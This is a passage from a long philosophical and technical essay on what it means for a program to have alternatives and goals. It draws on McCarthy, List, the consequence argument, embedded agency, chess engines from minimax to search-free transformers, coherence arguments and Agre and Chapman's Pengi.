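John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined what one part of a deterministic system can do by imagining its output wires disconnected and signals fed in from outside instead. The part *can* bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those wires would lead to it. This definition, which doesn't depend on what the machine believes, appears in McCarthy (2000) and revises an idea that he and Patrick Hayes published in 1969.

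In his example, three connected machines all start at 0. In the first step, machine 1 sends a 2 to machine 2, which adds it to its own number. If machine 1 had sent a 1, machine 2 would have reached 1, but now it never will, because its number never goes down. So machine 1 can put machine 2 at 1, but won't. Machine 3 can't put machine 2 at 1, because whatever it sends, the 2 from machine 1 takes machine 2 past 1.

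By this definition the truck could have gone to the garage, whether or not the planner considered it. FF might not have considered it, because it uses a relaxed plan to select promising actions and tries only those at first. McCarthy therefore distinguishes having choices from knowing about them. He says that a chess program has a little free will because it goes through alternatives, and that a car has none.

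What a system can do depends on where we make the cut. If we make it at a person's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would carry him over. If we cut at the nerves leading to the muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle without ever having learned. For it to be true that he can't dial the President's secret number, we have to cut deeper still, between his decision and his knowledge. McCarthy concludes that there is no single best meaning of "can".

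Both accounts face an old objection to defining "could" as "would have, if they had chosen to". The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to choose to, so it seems wrong to say that he could take one. A similar case arises for the planner if a programmer gives the garage a penalty so large that no delivery could outweigh it. The search still generates the garage and rejects it, as it did before.

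A defender can point out that the two planners respond differently to reasons. If the parcel were at the garage, the ordinary planner would send the truck there, and the one with the penalty would not. This seems to be the right repair, but it means that whether an option was open depends on both the label and whether some change in the goal or the facts would have led the planner to take it.

### Possibility at the level of the agent

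List proposes three conditions for free will. A system must act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternative courses of action, and those states must make the difference to what it does. Many philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism drop the requirement of alternatives. They cite Martin Luther, who reportedly said of his stand against the Church that he could do no other. List keeps the requirement. He thinks Luther could have given in, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do.

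List reconciles alternatives with deterministic hardware by making possibility relative to a level of description. The exact state of every circuit in a computer allows only one next state. A description of the same computer in terms of its goals and information leaves out most of that detail and may allow several. Suppose the truck has to bring one parcel from A and another from B back to the depot. Going to A first and going to B first both take seven actions, and the planner picks whichever comes first in its memory. Someone who knows only its goal, its map and its preference for short plans cannot tell which it will pick, and at that level of description both are possible.

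This works for ties, but in the original delivery the same three facts leave only one first move, driving to A. List's answer doesn't depend on ties. When we explain why an agent did one thing rather than another, we assume that it had several options, evaluated them and picked one. For example, List dislikes alcohol, and his friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still has a choice each time. This answer requires leaving an agent's preferences out of the conditions that determine what is possible for it, and a critic can fairly ask why they should be left out.

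List would ascribe free will to an optimizing program only where an explanation in terms of choices is clearly better than one without them. For a simple chess computer, we could state a rule that takes each position to the next without mentioning choice, though he concedes that stating the rule may require mentioning the computer's goals. By this standard the delivery planner has no free will, but the same code working on a thousand trucks might. It would be strange if the planner gained alternatives merely because people found it harder to follow. List can reply that a good explanation is only evidence of a capacity, and that free will comes in degrees.

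### The incompatibilist reply

Incompatibilists hold that nobody has free will if determinism is true. They are a minority in philosophy. List cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists. Peter van Inwagen set out the incompatibilists' best-known argument, the consequence argument, in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). If determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and the remote past, and since neither of these is up to us, our actions aren't either.

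In the formal version, N*p* means that *p* is true and nobody has ever had any choice about it. Van Inwagen uses two rules. The first is that nobody has a choice about a necessary truth. The second, which he calls Beta, is that if N*p* and N(if *p* then *q*), then N*q*. Let *H* be the state of the world in the distant past, *L* the laws of nature, and *P* any true statement about what somebody does.

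1. Determinism implies that, necessarily, if *H*, then if *L* then *P*.
2. So N(if *H*, then if *L* then *P*), by the first rule.
3. N*H*, since nobody has a choice about the distant past.
4. So N(if *L* then *P*), by Beta.
5. N*L*, since nobody has a choice about the laws.
6. So N*P*, by Beta again.

The argument also applies to the planner if *H* is the initial contents of its memory and *L* is its program. The planner chose neither, and together they imply that the truck goes to A.

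Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a flaw in Beta. Suppose I left a coin in my pocket. I had no choice about its not landing heads, because I couldn't have made it land heads, and the same goes for tails. Van Inwagen's rules then imply that I had no choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But I did, because I could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the definition of N to avoid it, so the flaw did not settle the dispute.

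David Lewis had already questioned the premise about the laws, in a 1981 reply to an earlier version of the argument. Suppose I didn't raise my hand but was able to. If determinism is true and I had raised it, some law would have failed slightly beforehand. This doesn't give me the power to break laws, because raising my hand would neither be nor cause a breach of any law. McCarthy's cut treats the planner in the same way. To work out what would happen if the truck went to the garage, we suppose the output is different and leave everything earlier as it was, although the program would then not have run as written.

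Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), argues that determinism would rule out all action, not only free action. In her view, to act is to settle something that was open, such as whether one's arm will move. If the past and the laws had already settled everything, nobody could settle anything, and there would be no agents. She counts many animals as agents, so she doesn't require sophisticated deliberation. But both a deterministic planner and the robot with the table fail her test.

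The two sides can agree on every fact about how the planner works and what it will do, but they disagree about what to hold fixed when asking whether an action was open. Van Inwagen and Steward hold fixed the whole past and the laws of nature, which leaves one possible action. Yudkowsky, McCarthy and List hold fixed only the circumstances in which the planner has to choose. The second approach seems better for explaining what the planner does, since the first doesn't distinguish between considering the garage and never having heard of it. This doesn't refute the incompatibilists, whose main concern is whether anyone deserves praise or blame.

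### Deliberation requires copies

Making the planner indeterministic would not obviously help. If radioactive decay determined which of the two equally short routes it took, the choice would be open in the incompatibilists' sense, but the planner would hardly be more of an agent. Robert Kane, however, thinks that free will originates in moments when a person is torn between two options, and that quantum randomness enters into the effort to decide.

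*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) raises a problem for such theories that is unrelated to luck. In the paper, an agent must build a world model, use it to evaluate the likely results of alternative actions, and reliably perform the best one. One example is a choice between walking to campus and taking the bus. If exercise is worth 5, getting wet is worth −10 and the chance of rain is 0.8, walking has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, which the agent compares with that of the bus. The agent needs the same information twice to make this comparison, once for each option. The delivery planner likewise uses its description of the starting state three times, once for each road out of the depot.

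Ordinary computers copy information so easily that nobody notices this requirement. A quantum system, however, can be in a superposition of two states, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Suppose that a device correctly copies |0⟩ and also |1⟩. Quantum operations are linear, which means that the device acts on each part of a superposition separately, so its output is

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

Two independent copies of the superposition would instead be

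α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

These are the same only if α or β is zero, so no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. This is the no-cloning theorem. Adlam and colleagues conclude that a purely quantum system, in which superpositions never break down, cannot deliberate.

They consider several ways round this. The system could test one action, undo the test and try another, but undoing a test also erases its result. In a world that happened to supply many identical copies of each state, it could run the tests, but no quantum operation would reliably compare the results and carry out the better action. It could also make imperfect copies to use as models, but these get worse the more options it considers. On a scale where a perfect copy scores 1 and a random guess averages 1/2, the best method scores 5/6 for two copies and falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies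 increases.

However, the system can copy every state it encounters exactly if those states are known in advance to belong to a particular set of perfectly distinguishable states. Contact with their surroundings puts large objects into states of this kind, so the result doesn't rule out agents such as computers and people in a quantum universe.

The conclusion depends on a definition of agency that requires an agent to compare predictions, so it doesn't apply to thermostats or bacteria. It also leaves the question of determinism open, since Adlam and colleagues allow deliberation to be deterministic or partly random. But it raises a problem for Kane. If the randomness enters only after the person has compared the options, it only selects between two finished evaluations, which is less than Kane wants. If it enters during the effort to decide, the person may still need to think of a third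 option and make a new copy of the model, and Kane would have to explain how a brain in a superposition of two intentions could do that.

### When the planner is on its own map

The delivery planner can suppose that the truck goes to the garage without contradicting anything in its model, because the map shows the truck but not the program that controls the truck. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, so he can work out what each button would do. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so her own choice is a fact about that world that she might be able to predict.

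The standard example of the trouble this causes is the *five-and-ten problem*. A program can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and it is designed to get as much money as possible. Its premises include its own code and the rule that it gets whatever it takes. It searches at length for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time, the program always takes the five, even though this procedure looks safe.

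Let *S* be the statement "if the program takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". The reasoning is as follows:

1. Suppose that there is a proof of *S*. The program will find it and take the five.
2. The first half of *S* is then true. So is the second half, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the program doesn't take the ten.
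3. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true. The program can prove this about itself.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" can also prove *S*.
5. So there is a proof of *S*, and the program takes the five.

The program rejects the ten because of a proof that taking it would yield nothing, and the proved statement is true only because the program rejects the ten. Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. If the program is certain that it won't take the ten, it has to divide zero by zero to calculate the expected value conditional on taking it.

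*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses what such a program should do instead. One method is to cut the action off from its causes in a diagram of the situation, set it to each option in turn, and see what follows. This is much like McCarthy's cutting of the wires. It gives the right answer here, since setting the action to "ten" yields ten dollars.

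The method gives a disputed result when the world contains a copy of the program. Suppose two identical programs must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that varies only its own action treats the other's as fixed. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*p* and defecting has one of 2*p* + 1, so both programs defect and get 1. Many decision theorists accept defecting as rational. Soares and Fallenstein object that identical programs cannot act differently, so the comparison relies on logically impossible outcomes.

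Another program searches for proofs in a different order. It starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that some action leads to it. In the five-and-ten problem, it first looks for a proof that taking the five leads to ten dollars. A proof that it never takes the five would count as a proof of this, but the program would then take the five, making the proof wrong. If its logic is sound, no such proof exists, so it moves on to the other bill, proves that taking the ten leads to ten dollars, and takes it. No real program could run this method in general, because it would have to determine whether a proof exists before finding one.

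The method also fails when we ask what *another* deterministic program should have done. Suppose that a program always picks "low" from low, medium and high payoffs. We can prove that it never picks "medium". Because a false premise implies anything, we can also prove that if it picks "medium", it earns the highest payoff. If the method checks "medium" before "high", it recommends "medium".

Soares and Fallenstein say it isn't clear that a satisfactory general account of such questions exists. This leaves a gap in Yudkowsky's explanation of "could", which relies on what *would* happen if the planner chose differently. For the truck, the planner can work that out from the map. A planner whose model includes its own program also needs a rule for which facts about that program to set aside when it considers an action the program will not take.

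## Chess programs: search guided by utility

A chess program can't rely on a fixed sequence of actions to produce checkmate, because its opponent makes every second move. Often the program can't force a win at all, but it still matters whether it draws or loses.

### From goals to rankings

Chess programs use a utility, such as 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, because a program whose only goal was checkmate would not distinguish between a draw and a loss once it could no longer win. A utility makes a state good or bad only in comparison with others, so the program has to examine the alternatives, whereas a search for a goal can stop at the first state that satisfies it.

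A search can rarely follow a game to its end, because a typical position has about thirty legal moves, and each of them leads to a position with about thirty more. The program looks a few moves ahead and then applies an *evaluation function*, which estimates the utility of an unfinished game. The traditional method is to count 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and to adjust the total for such things as the safety of the king. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, use a standard formula to turn a lead of *c* hundredths of a pawn into a percentage chance of winning:

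win % = 100 / (1 + *e*<sup>−0.00368*c*</sup>)

A lead of one pawn gives a 59 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of a queen gives 96 per cent. The evaluation function resembles a planner's heuristic, but it estimates how well the game will turn out rather than how many steps remain.

### Minimax and a cut-off

Suppose the program has three moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and the evaluation function gives these scores for the resulting positions:

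| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The *minimax* rule values each move by the lowest score that the opponent's replies can lead to, then picks the move with the highest value. Here it picks C, which guarantees 4. A program that went for the highest possible score would play B, which can lead to 9, but the opponent would choose the reply that leads to 2. In a deeper tree, the program works from the bottom up, taking the highest value wherever it is to move and the lowest wherever the opponent is.

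The program can reach the same decision without evaluating all six positions. When it reaches B, it has found that A guarantees 3. The first reply to B leads to 2, so the opponent can hold B to 2 or less. B is therefore worse than A, and the program skips the second reply, which leads to the position worth 9. This shortcut, called *alpha-beta pruning*, never changes the value that minimax finds for the position. With thirty moves in every position and a search four moves deep, plain minimax evaluates 30⁴ = 810,000 positions. Alpha-beta pruning can reduce this to 2 × 30² − 1 = 1,799, but only if the program examines the best moves first.

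Minimax uses only the order of the scores. If we replaced the six numbers in the table with 1 to 6, keeping their order, minimax would still choose C.

### When chance comes in

Order is not enough when the program, or a person, has to weigh probabilities. The *expected utility* of an action *A* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *O*, each weighted by its probability if *A* is taken:

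EU(*A*) = Σ<sub>*O*</sub> *U*(*O*) × prob(*O* | *A*)

Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and a player can either accept a draw or play on with a 40 per cent chance of winning, a 30 per cent chance of drawing and a 30 per cent chance of losing. Playing on has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55, so it is slightly better. If a draw would almost certainly win the player the tournament, and is therefore worth 0.9, the expected utility of playing on rises to 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.67, but accepting the draw is now clearly better. The player ranks the three results in the same order in both cases, but the better choice changes because a draw is now worth almost as much as a win.

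### AlphaZero's tree search

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, which indicates how promising the move looks, and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program then uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree one position at a time. The name comes from older programs, which judged a position by playing random games from it, whereas AlphaZero uses the network's estimate.

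Each round of the search starts at the current position and moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not in the tree yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the record of every move on the way there, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. At each position *s* on the way down, the program selects the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *C* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

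*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average result, for the player making the move, of the rounds that have gone through it. *P*(*s*, *a*) is the network's probability for the move. *N*(*s*) is the number of rounds that have gone through the position, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number that continued with this move. *C* sets the weight of the second term, which is a bonus for moves that look promising but have been searched little. The bonus shrinks as the search returns to them.

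For example, if a position has had 100 rounds and *C* is 1.25, the calculation might be:

| Move | *Q* | *P* | Rounds so far | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.5 | 70 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.3 | 24 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The search tries C next, although A has the best record. If C does no better than before, its bonus drops to 0.31 and the search goes back to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most rounds. *Q* is an average, whereas minimax takes the lowest score. The average still tends towards the minimax value because the rounds increasingly concentrate on each side's best moves.

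IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran an alpha-beta search on special-purpose chips and could examine about 200 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 a second, but it won 155 games and lost 6 in a thousand-game match against Stockfish, an alpha-beta program that examined about 60 million a second. These counts show that a program can replace much of its searching with better judgement about where to search, although they don't measure total computation, because running a large network on one position takes far more computation than adding up pieces.

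### Plans that can always be extended

Ranking outcomes works well in chess. Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that a similar method for plans, ranking them by expected utility and adopting the best, fails for anything that has to act in the world at large.

He agrees that single actions are the wrong things to rank. Suppose a ton of gold and a ton of silver need moving, and the only truck is rated for one ton. Carrying both at once may damage the springs, but it could still be better than carrying only the gold or only the silver. Making two trips would be better still, and the first trip makes sense only as part of that plan. A chess program evaluates each move together with its best continuation, so it can find a queen sacrifice that gains an advantage three moves later.

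Ranking plans leads to a different problem, because plans differ in how much they cover and there is almost always a longer one that is worth more. In Pollock's example, an office robot has to deliver a copy of a document to either of two offices. If the delivery is worth 10, and the trip subtracts 2 for office 1 and 3 for office 2, the plans are worth 8 and 7. They compete because a second delivery adds nothing, so doing both would be worth only 5. The plan of going to office 2 and then recharging the battery also competes with going to office 1, and if recharging adds 4, that plan is worth 11. Going to office 1 and then recharging is worth 12, but adding another errand to the trip to office 2 could produce a plan worth more than that. A rule of adopting a plan only if no competitor is worth more would therefore hardly ever let the robot adopt anything.

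We might try to stop this by comparing only *universal plans*, which specify an action for every situation in the rest of the robot's existence and so can't be added to. Pollock replies that no real agent could find one. Even an agent that distinguished only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to choose an action for each of 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) situations.

He proposes comparing *master plans* instead. A master plan combines all the plans an agent has adopted but not yet carried out. If the robot already plans to recharge, adding office 1 makes its master plan worth 12 and adding office 2 makes it worth 11, so the recharging no longer decides the comparison. The robot can keep improving its master plan without ever having the best possible one.

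The objection does not apply to chess, because the rules fix what the program can do and when the game ends, and nothing outside the game matters. Pollock calls such closed problems toy problems, however hard they are. If he is right, "picks the option with the highest expected utility" can describe a chess program but is a poor definition of an agent in general.

### The queen that came out early

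Daniel Dennett introduced the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of a chess computer. He distinguished three ways to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics to work out what the circuits will do. From the *design stance*, we work out the move from the program, assuming that the machine runs as intended. Neither is practical during a game, even for the people who wrote the program. From the *intentional stance*, we assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, then work out the best move and expect the computer to play it.

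A minimax program predicts its opponent in much the same way. It has no information about how the opponent works, so it assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program.

On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict it in this way, whatever its internal workings. In a later essay, he reported that a chess programmer had said of a rival's program, "it thinks it should get its queen out early." This description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, even though the program contained no line to that effect.

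This could happen if the evaluation function gives a small bonus for each square a piece can move to. The queen cannot move at all at the start of the game, and it can reach 27 squares from the middle of an empty board. Bringing it out therefore raises the score more than moving other pieces does, and a search too shallow to reach the point where the opponent's pieces chase the queen will choose that move. Halving the bonus may stop the program from bringing its queen out early, without removing any rule about queens.

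The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought that beliefs and desires are representations in the mind, answered that his theory doesn't require every such rule to be written down. It requires representations of the things that thinking operates on, such as the positions and threats the program considers. This seems a fair answer about the queen. But the program does contain a score for checkmate, and changing that score would change its play throughout. So although "it wants to win" and "it wants its queen out" may predict moves equally well, only the desire to win corresponds to something the search uses as a goal.

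### A table that plays chess

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) objects to judging a mind by its behaviour. Block imagined a machine that holds an hour's conversation by looking up each reply in a huge table, which programmers had filled with sensible answers to everything anyone might say. The machine would sound intelligent, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

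The same construction works for chess. Suppose a strong program always plays the same move in the same position, and its move for every legal position is stored in a table. The table is a universal plan for chess, and it plays exactly the same games as the program without search, scores or predictions. The intentional stance works equally well for predicting the table and the program, so by Dennett's standard both want to win.

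A defender of Dennett can reply that no such table could exist. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and even with one iron atom for each, the table would weigh as much as a large asteroid. So anything that plays well in practice must do something cleverer than look up stored moves. This makes the table irrelevant to how we should judge the machines we meet, but Block's point was about what words like "want" mean. If the table would not want to win, then being predictable is not the same as wanting.

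As with the errand robot's hand-written table, the difference shows when somebody changes the goal. A programmer can make a minimax program play for a draw by changing the scores for the possible results, but would have to replace the table's moves one by one. Someone did once use a goal to choose those moves, but the goal belonged to the process that filled in the table. (The minimax program's goal also came from a programmer, and Searle's objection to borrowed meanings applies to it as much as to SHRDLU.)

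### Strong chess without a search

Ruoss and colleagues built something between the minimax program and Block's table. They took ten million games from Lichess, a chess website, and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single computer about 8,864 days to calculate one at a time. They then trained a neural network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict Stockfish's estimate from only the position and the move. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

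The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 per cent.) It solved 95.4 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 95.6 per cent for AlphaZero with search and 99.8 per cent for Stockfish. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so its score did not come from memorised answers.

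The network's rating against other programs was only 2299. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites the gap between this and its rating against people to illustrate that a rating depends on the pool of players. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign lost games, whereas programs play on, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

The network sometimes drew or lost games that it should have won. Its training data, which came from Stockfish, gave every forced checkmate a value of 100 per cent, however many moves it took. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have mated in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five. The network has no record of its earlier moves, so on its next turn it might start on yet another route. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a rule to consult Stockfish once the top five moves all look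 like certain wins.

Assuming that the network wants to win will lead to wrong predictions in such positions. A better assumption is that it wants to keep its predicted chance of winning high, which it does even as it fails to complete the win. This behaviour doesn't prove that a program lacks search, because a minimax program that gave every checkmate the same score could also put off the win. Programmers score quicker mates higher to prevent this.

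Giving the network a new goal is harder than giving minimax one. To make it play for a draw, a programmer could have it pick the move whose prediction is closest to 50 per cent. But 50 per cent can also mean a wild position that either side may win. The new goal would also affect only the final choice of move, because the predictions would still come from a search in which both sides were trying to win.

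Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a similar network under changed conditions. They trained it to predict Stockfish's chosen move directly, and removed positions that can arise only after a pawn has become another piece. On positions of the kind they had removed, it still made legal moves at least 97 per cent of the time. They then had it play three versions of chess against five deliberately weakened settings of a Stockfish program:

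| Version | What is different | Network's place out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 3rd |
| Chess960 | The back-row pieces start in a shuffled order | 5th |
| Horde | White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all | 6th |

The network did worst in Horde, which changes the aim of the game but also the look of the board, so the result does not isolate the effect of the new goal. With a Lichess rating of 1550 in standard chess, the network was also much weaker than the one built by Ruoss and colleagues. Ordinary Stockfish could not play Horde because White has no king for Black to checkmate, so the tournament used a version to which programmers had added the new rules. Its existing search then worked for the new goal without any training on Horde games.

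Networks that play without search have kept improving. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero won all five games against a player rated above 2100, using only its first choice of move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* argues that copying a player that searches is poor training for one that cannot, since a move that starts a long combination is no use to a player that will not find the rest of it. The paper proposes training such networks on their own games instead.

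The strongest programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, on a computer scale not comparable with Lichess ratings. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that a new network design added more than 100 points to Leela's rating and helped it beat Stockfish in major tournaments, but Leela used the network to guide a search. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one program rates 1,658 when it plays its network's first choice and 3,251 when it searches 100,000 times per move. The gains shrink as the search grows, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points.

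"Without search" means that the program around the network does not search. The network itself may still have learned to look ahead, and researchers have found signs of this in Leela's networks. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences for certain moves can override the look-ahead in these networks.

### Every policy maximises something

Dennett's standard at least requires the ascribed goal to predict something. Every system meets the weaker standard of behaving in a way that maximises *some* utility function.

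The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, makes this point against some people's inference that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be pursuing goals. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if to maximise an expected utility. Coherence arguments add that violating such axioms leads to avoidable losses. For instance, someone who will pay a penny to swap an orange for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for an orange ends up with the same orange and three pence less. Those who draw the inference reason that a sufficiently intelligent machine would avoid such losses.

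Shah replies with a construction that works for any policy. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

The policy earns 1 at every step, and any other policy earns less. Consider a chess program that always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order. It plays terribly, but by this utility function it plays perfectly. (Chess needs a small repair, because games differ in length. If the program loses after ten moves, it earns 10 points, and by departing from its rule once it might prolong the game and earn 40. We can fix this by awarding a single point for the whole game, and only if every move followed the rule.)

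If a utility function may refer to the actions themselves, every program maximises one, so the construction does not show that the alphabetical program has a goal. To write the function down, we must already know what the program does in every situation, so we cannot use it to predict anything new.

The claim rules out more behaviour if utility may depend only on the final outcome. *A simple toy coherence theorem* makes this restriction and notes that if earlier steps can also be rewarded, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards. In chess, the restriction means assigning values only to a win, a draw and a loss. Suppose a program faces two positions, each with one move that forces a win and one that forces a loss. If it chooses the win in one position and the loss in the other, no such values can explain both choices unless a win and a loss are worth the same.

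Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker version of the inference. She takes goal-directed behaviour to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards it. A system that cares to some extent about outcomes has a reason to change habits that make the outcomes it favours less likely. This is plausible, but it assumes that the system already cares about outcomes, which Shah's construction shows we cannot derive from the mathematics alone.

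### Requiring a search, or requiring a useful prediction

There are two main ways to make the claim that a system has a goal more informative. One is to examine how the system works internally. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well by an objective represented within it. A bottle cap, in their example, keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. The other way is to ask whether the supposed goal is simple and predicts the behaviour well. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but replies that behaviour seems goal-directed to us when it is *useful* to model it as maximising a utility.

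The chess players in this section come out differently on the two tests:

| Player | Searches by a score it represents? | Does "it plays to win" predict it well? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax program | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes |
| Block's table | No | Yes |
| Network that scores each legal move | Only among its own next moves | Yes, except in some won positions |
| Alphabetical program | No | No |

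The search test gives the answer Block wanted about the table, but it makes whether a program has a goal depend on details of its design. The program of Ruoss and colleagues scores about thirty moves and picks the best, which is arguably a very shallow search. They also trained a version that names a move directly, as Mészáros and colleagues did, and that version makes no such comparison unless one is hidden inside the network. It seems odd that only the first version should have a goal. Similarly, a grandmaster with seconds left often plays the first move that comes to mind, but nobody thinks the grandmaster has stopped wanting to win. A defender of the search test can answer that the grandmaster would start calculating again if there were time, which the network cannot do.

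By the prediction test, Shah's construction does not show that the alphabetical program has a goal. His utility function for the program is as long as a list of everything it does, whereas "it plays the first legal move in alphabetical order" is short, predicts every move and mentions no goal. For Stockfish, "it plays to win" is shorter than the program's code and lets even a beginner predict the result of a game against a strong amateur, though not the moves. Researchers have turned this kind of comparison into numerical measures of goal-directedness.

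Usefulness depends on who is predicting, which is also a difficulty for List's account of alternatives. Someone who could calculate the state of every circuit would never need to mention winning. Dennett, using the example of imaginary Martians who predict people particle by particle, replies that such observers would miss a real pattern. They could calculate that Stockfish will move its knight, but not see that dozens of different moves, on different boards and in different computers, all save a queen from attack. That pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions. But the moves in Block's table follow the same pattern, so anyone who denies that the table wants to win has to appeal to how it produces its moves.

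## Pengi: purposeful play without a plan

Pengi, a program that Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s, neither uses a planner nor learned from one. Some chess networks also play without searching, but they learned by copying a program that searches. Agre and Chapman (1987) call Pengi's play "complex, apparently planful activity" and say that it needs no explicit model of the world.

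Pengi plays the video game Pengo. The player steers a penguin around a board of ice cubes, while bees fly roughly towards the penguin and change direction at random every few seconds. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or by kicking an ice cube into it. The penguin can kill a bee only by kicking an ice cube into it. A kicked cube slides in a straight line until it hits something. A player who decides to sneak behind a particular cube and kick it at a particular bee often finds that the bee has left, or that another bee has kicked the cube away.

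### Looking instead of remembering

Pengi has a visual system and a central system. The visual system offers about twenty operations, such as finding a moving object near the penguin or checking whether two objects are in line. Most of them use *markers*, six pointers that the program can place on objects and that follow the objects as they move. A *visual routine* is a pattern of such operations. For example, to find out what a sliding cube will hit, Pengi starts from the marker on that cube, follows the direction of the slide and drops a second marker on the first thing in the way.

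The central system consists of several hundred logic gates. At each clock tick, it takes the visual system's latest answers and those from the tick before, and sends out a joystick movement and a new set of requests. It has no other memory, so it cannot store a plan or a list of where everything is. The markers' positions are most of what carries over from one moment to the next.

Pengi's simulated visual system reads the positions of objects from the game's own data instead of processing a picture (Agre, 1988, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*). Pengi therefore shows how little a player has to remember if looking is quick and reliable, without showing that it is.

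### The bee I am attacking

A conventional program would give each bee a name, such as BEE-34, and track its position. Pengi uses what Agre calls *deictic representation*, which picks things out by their relation to the player and to what the player is doing, as in "the bee I am attacking" or "the ice cube I am kicking". These phrases are only the designers' labels for wires and markers. If Pengi attacks one bee now and another a minute later, the same circuits handle both, and the program doesn't represent them as different bees.

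This saves a great deal of bookkeeping, but it can lead to mistakes. Agre was once reading a newspaper at an outdoor café and put his coffee mug on it to stop it blowing away. A little later he picked up the mug to drink, and the newspaper blew away. He had been treating the mug as both "the cup I am drinking from" and "the paperweight" without connecting the two.

### From noticing a bee to kicking the ice

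At the start of a game, Pengi puts marker 0 on the penguin, where it stays. Marker 2 keeps switching between the moving objects nearby. When it lands on a bee closer to the penguin than the bee under marker 1, marker 1 moves to the new bee, which becomes the one to attack or escape from.

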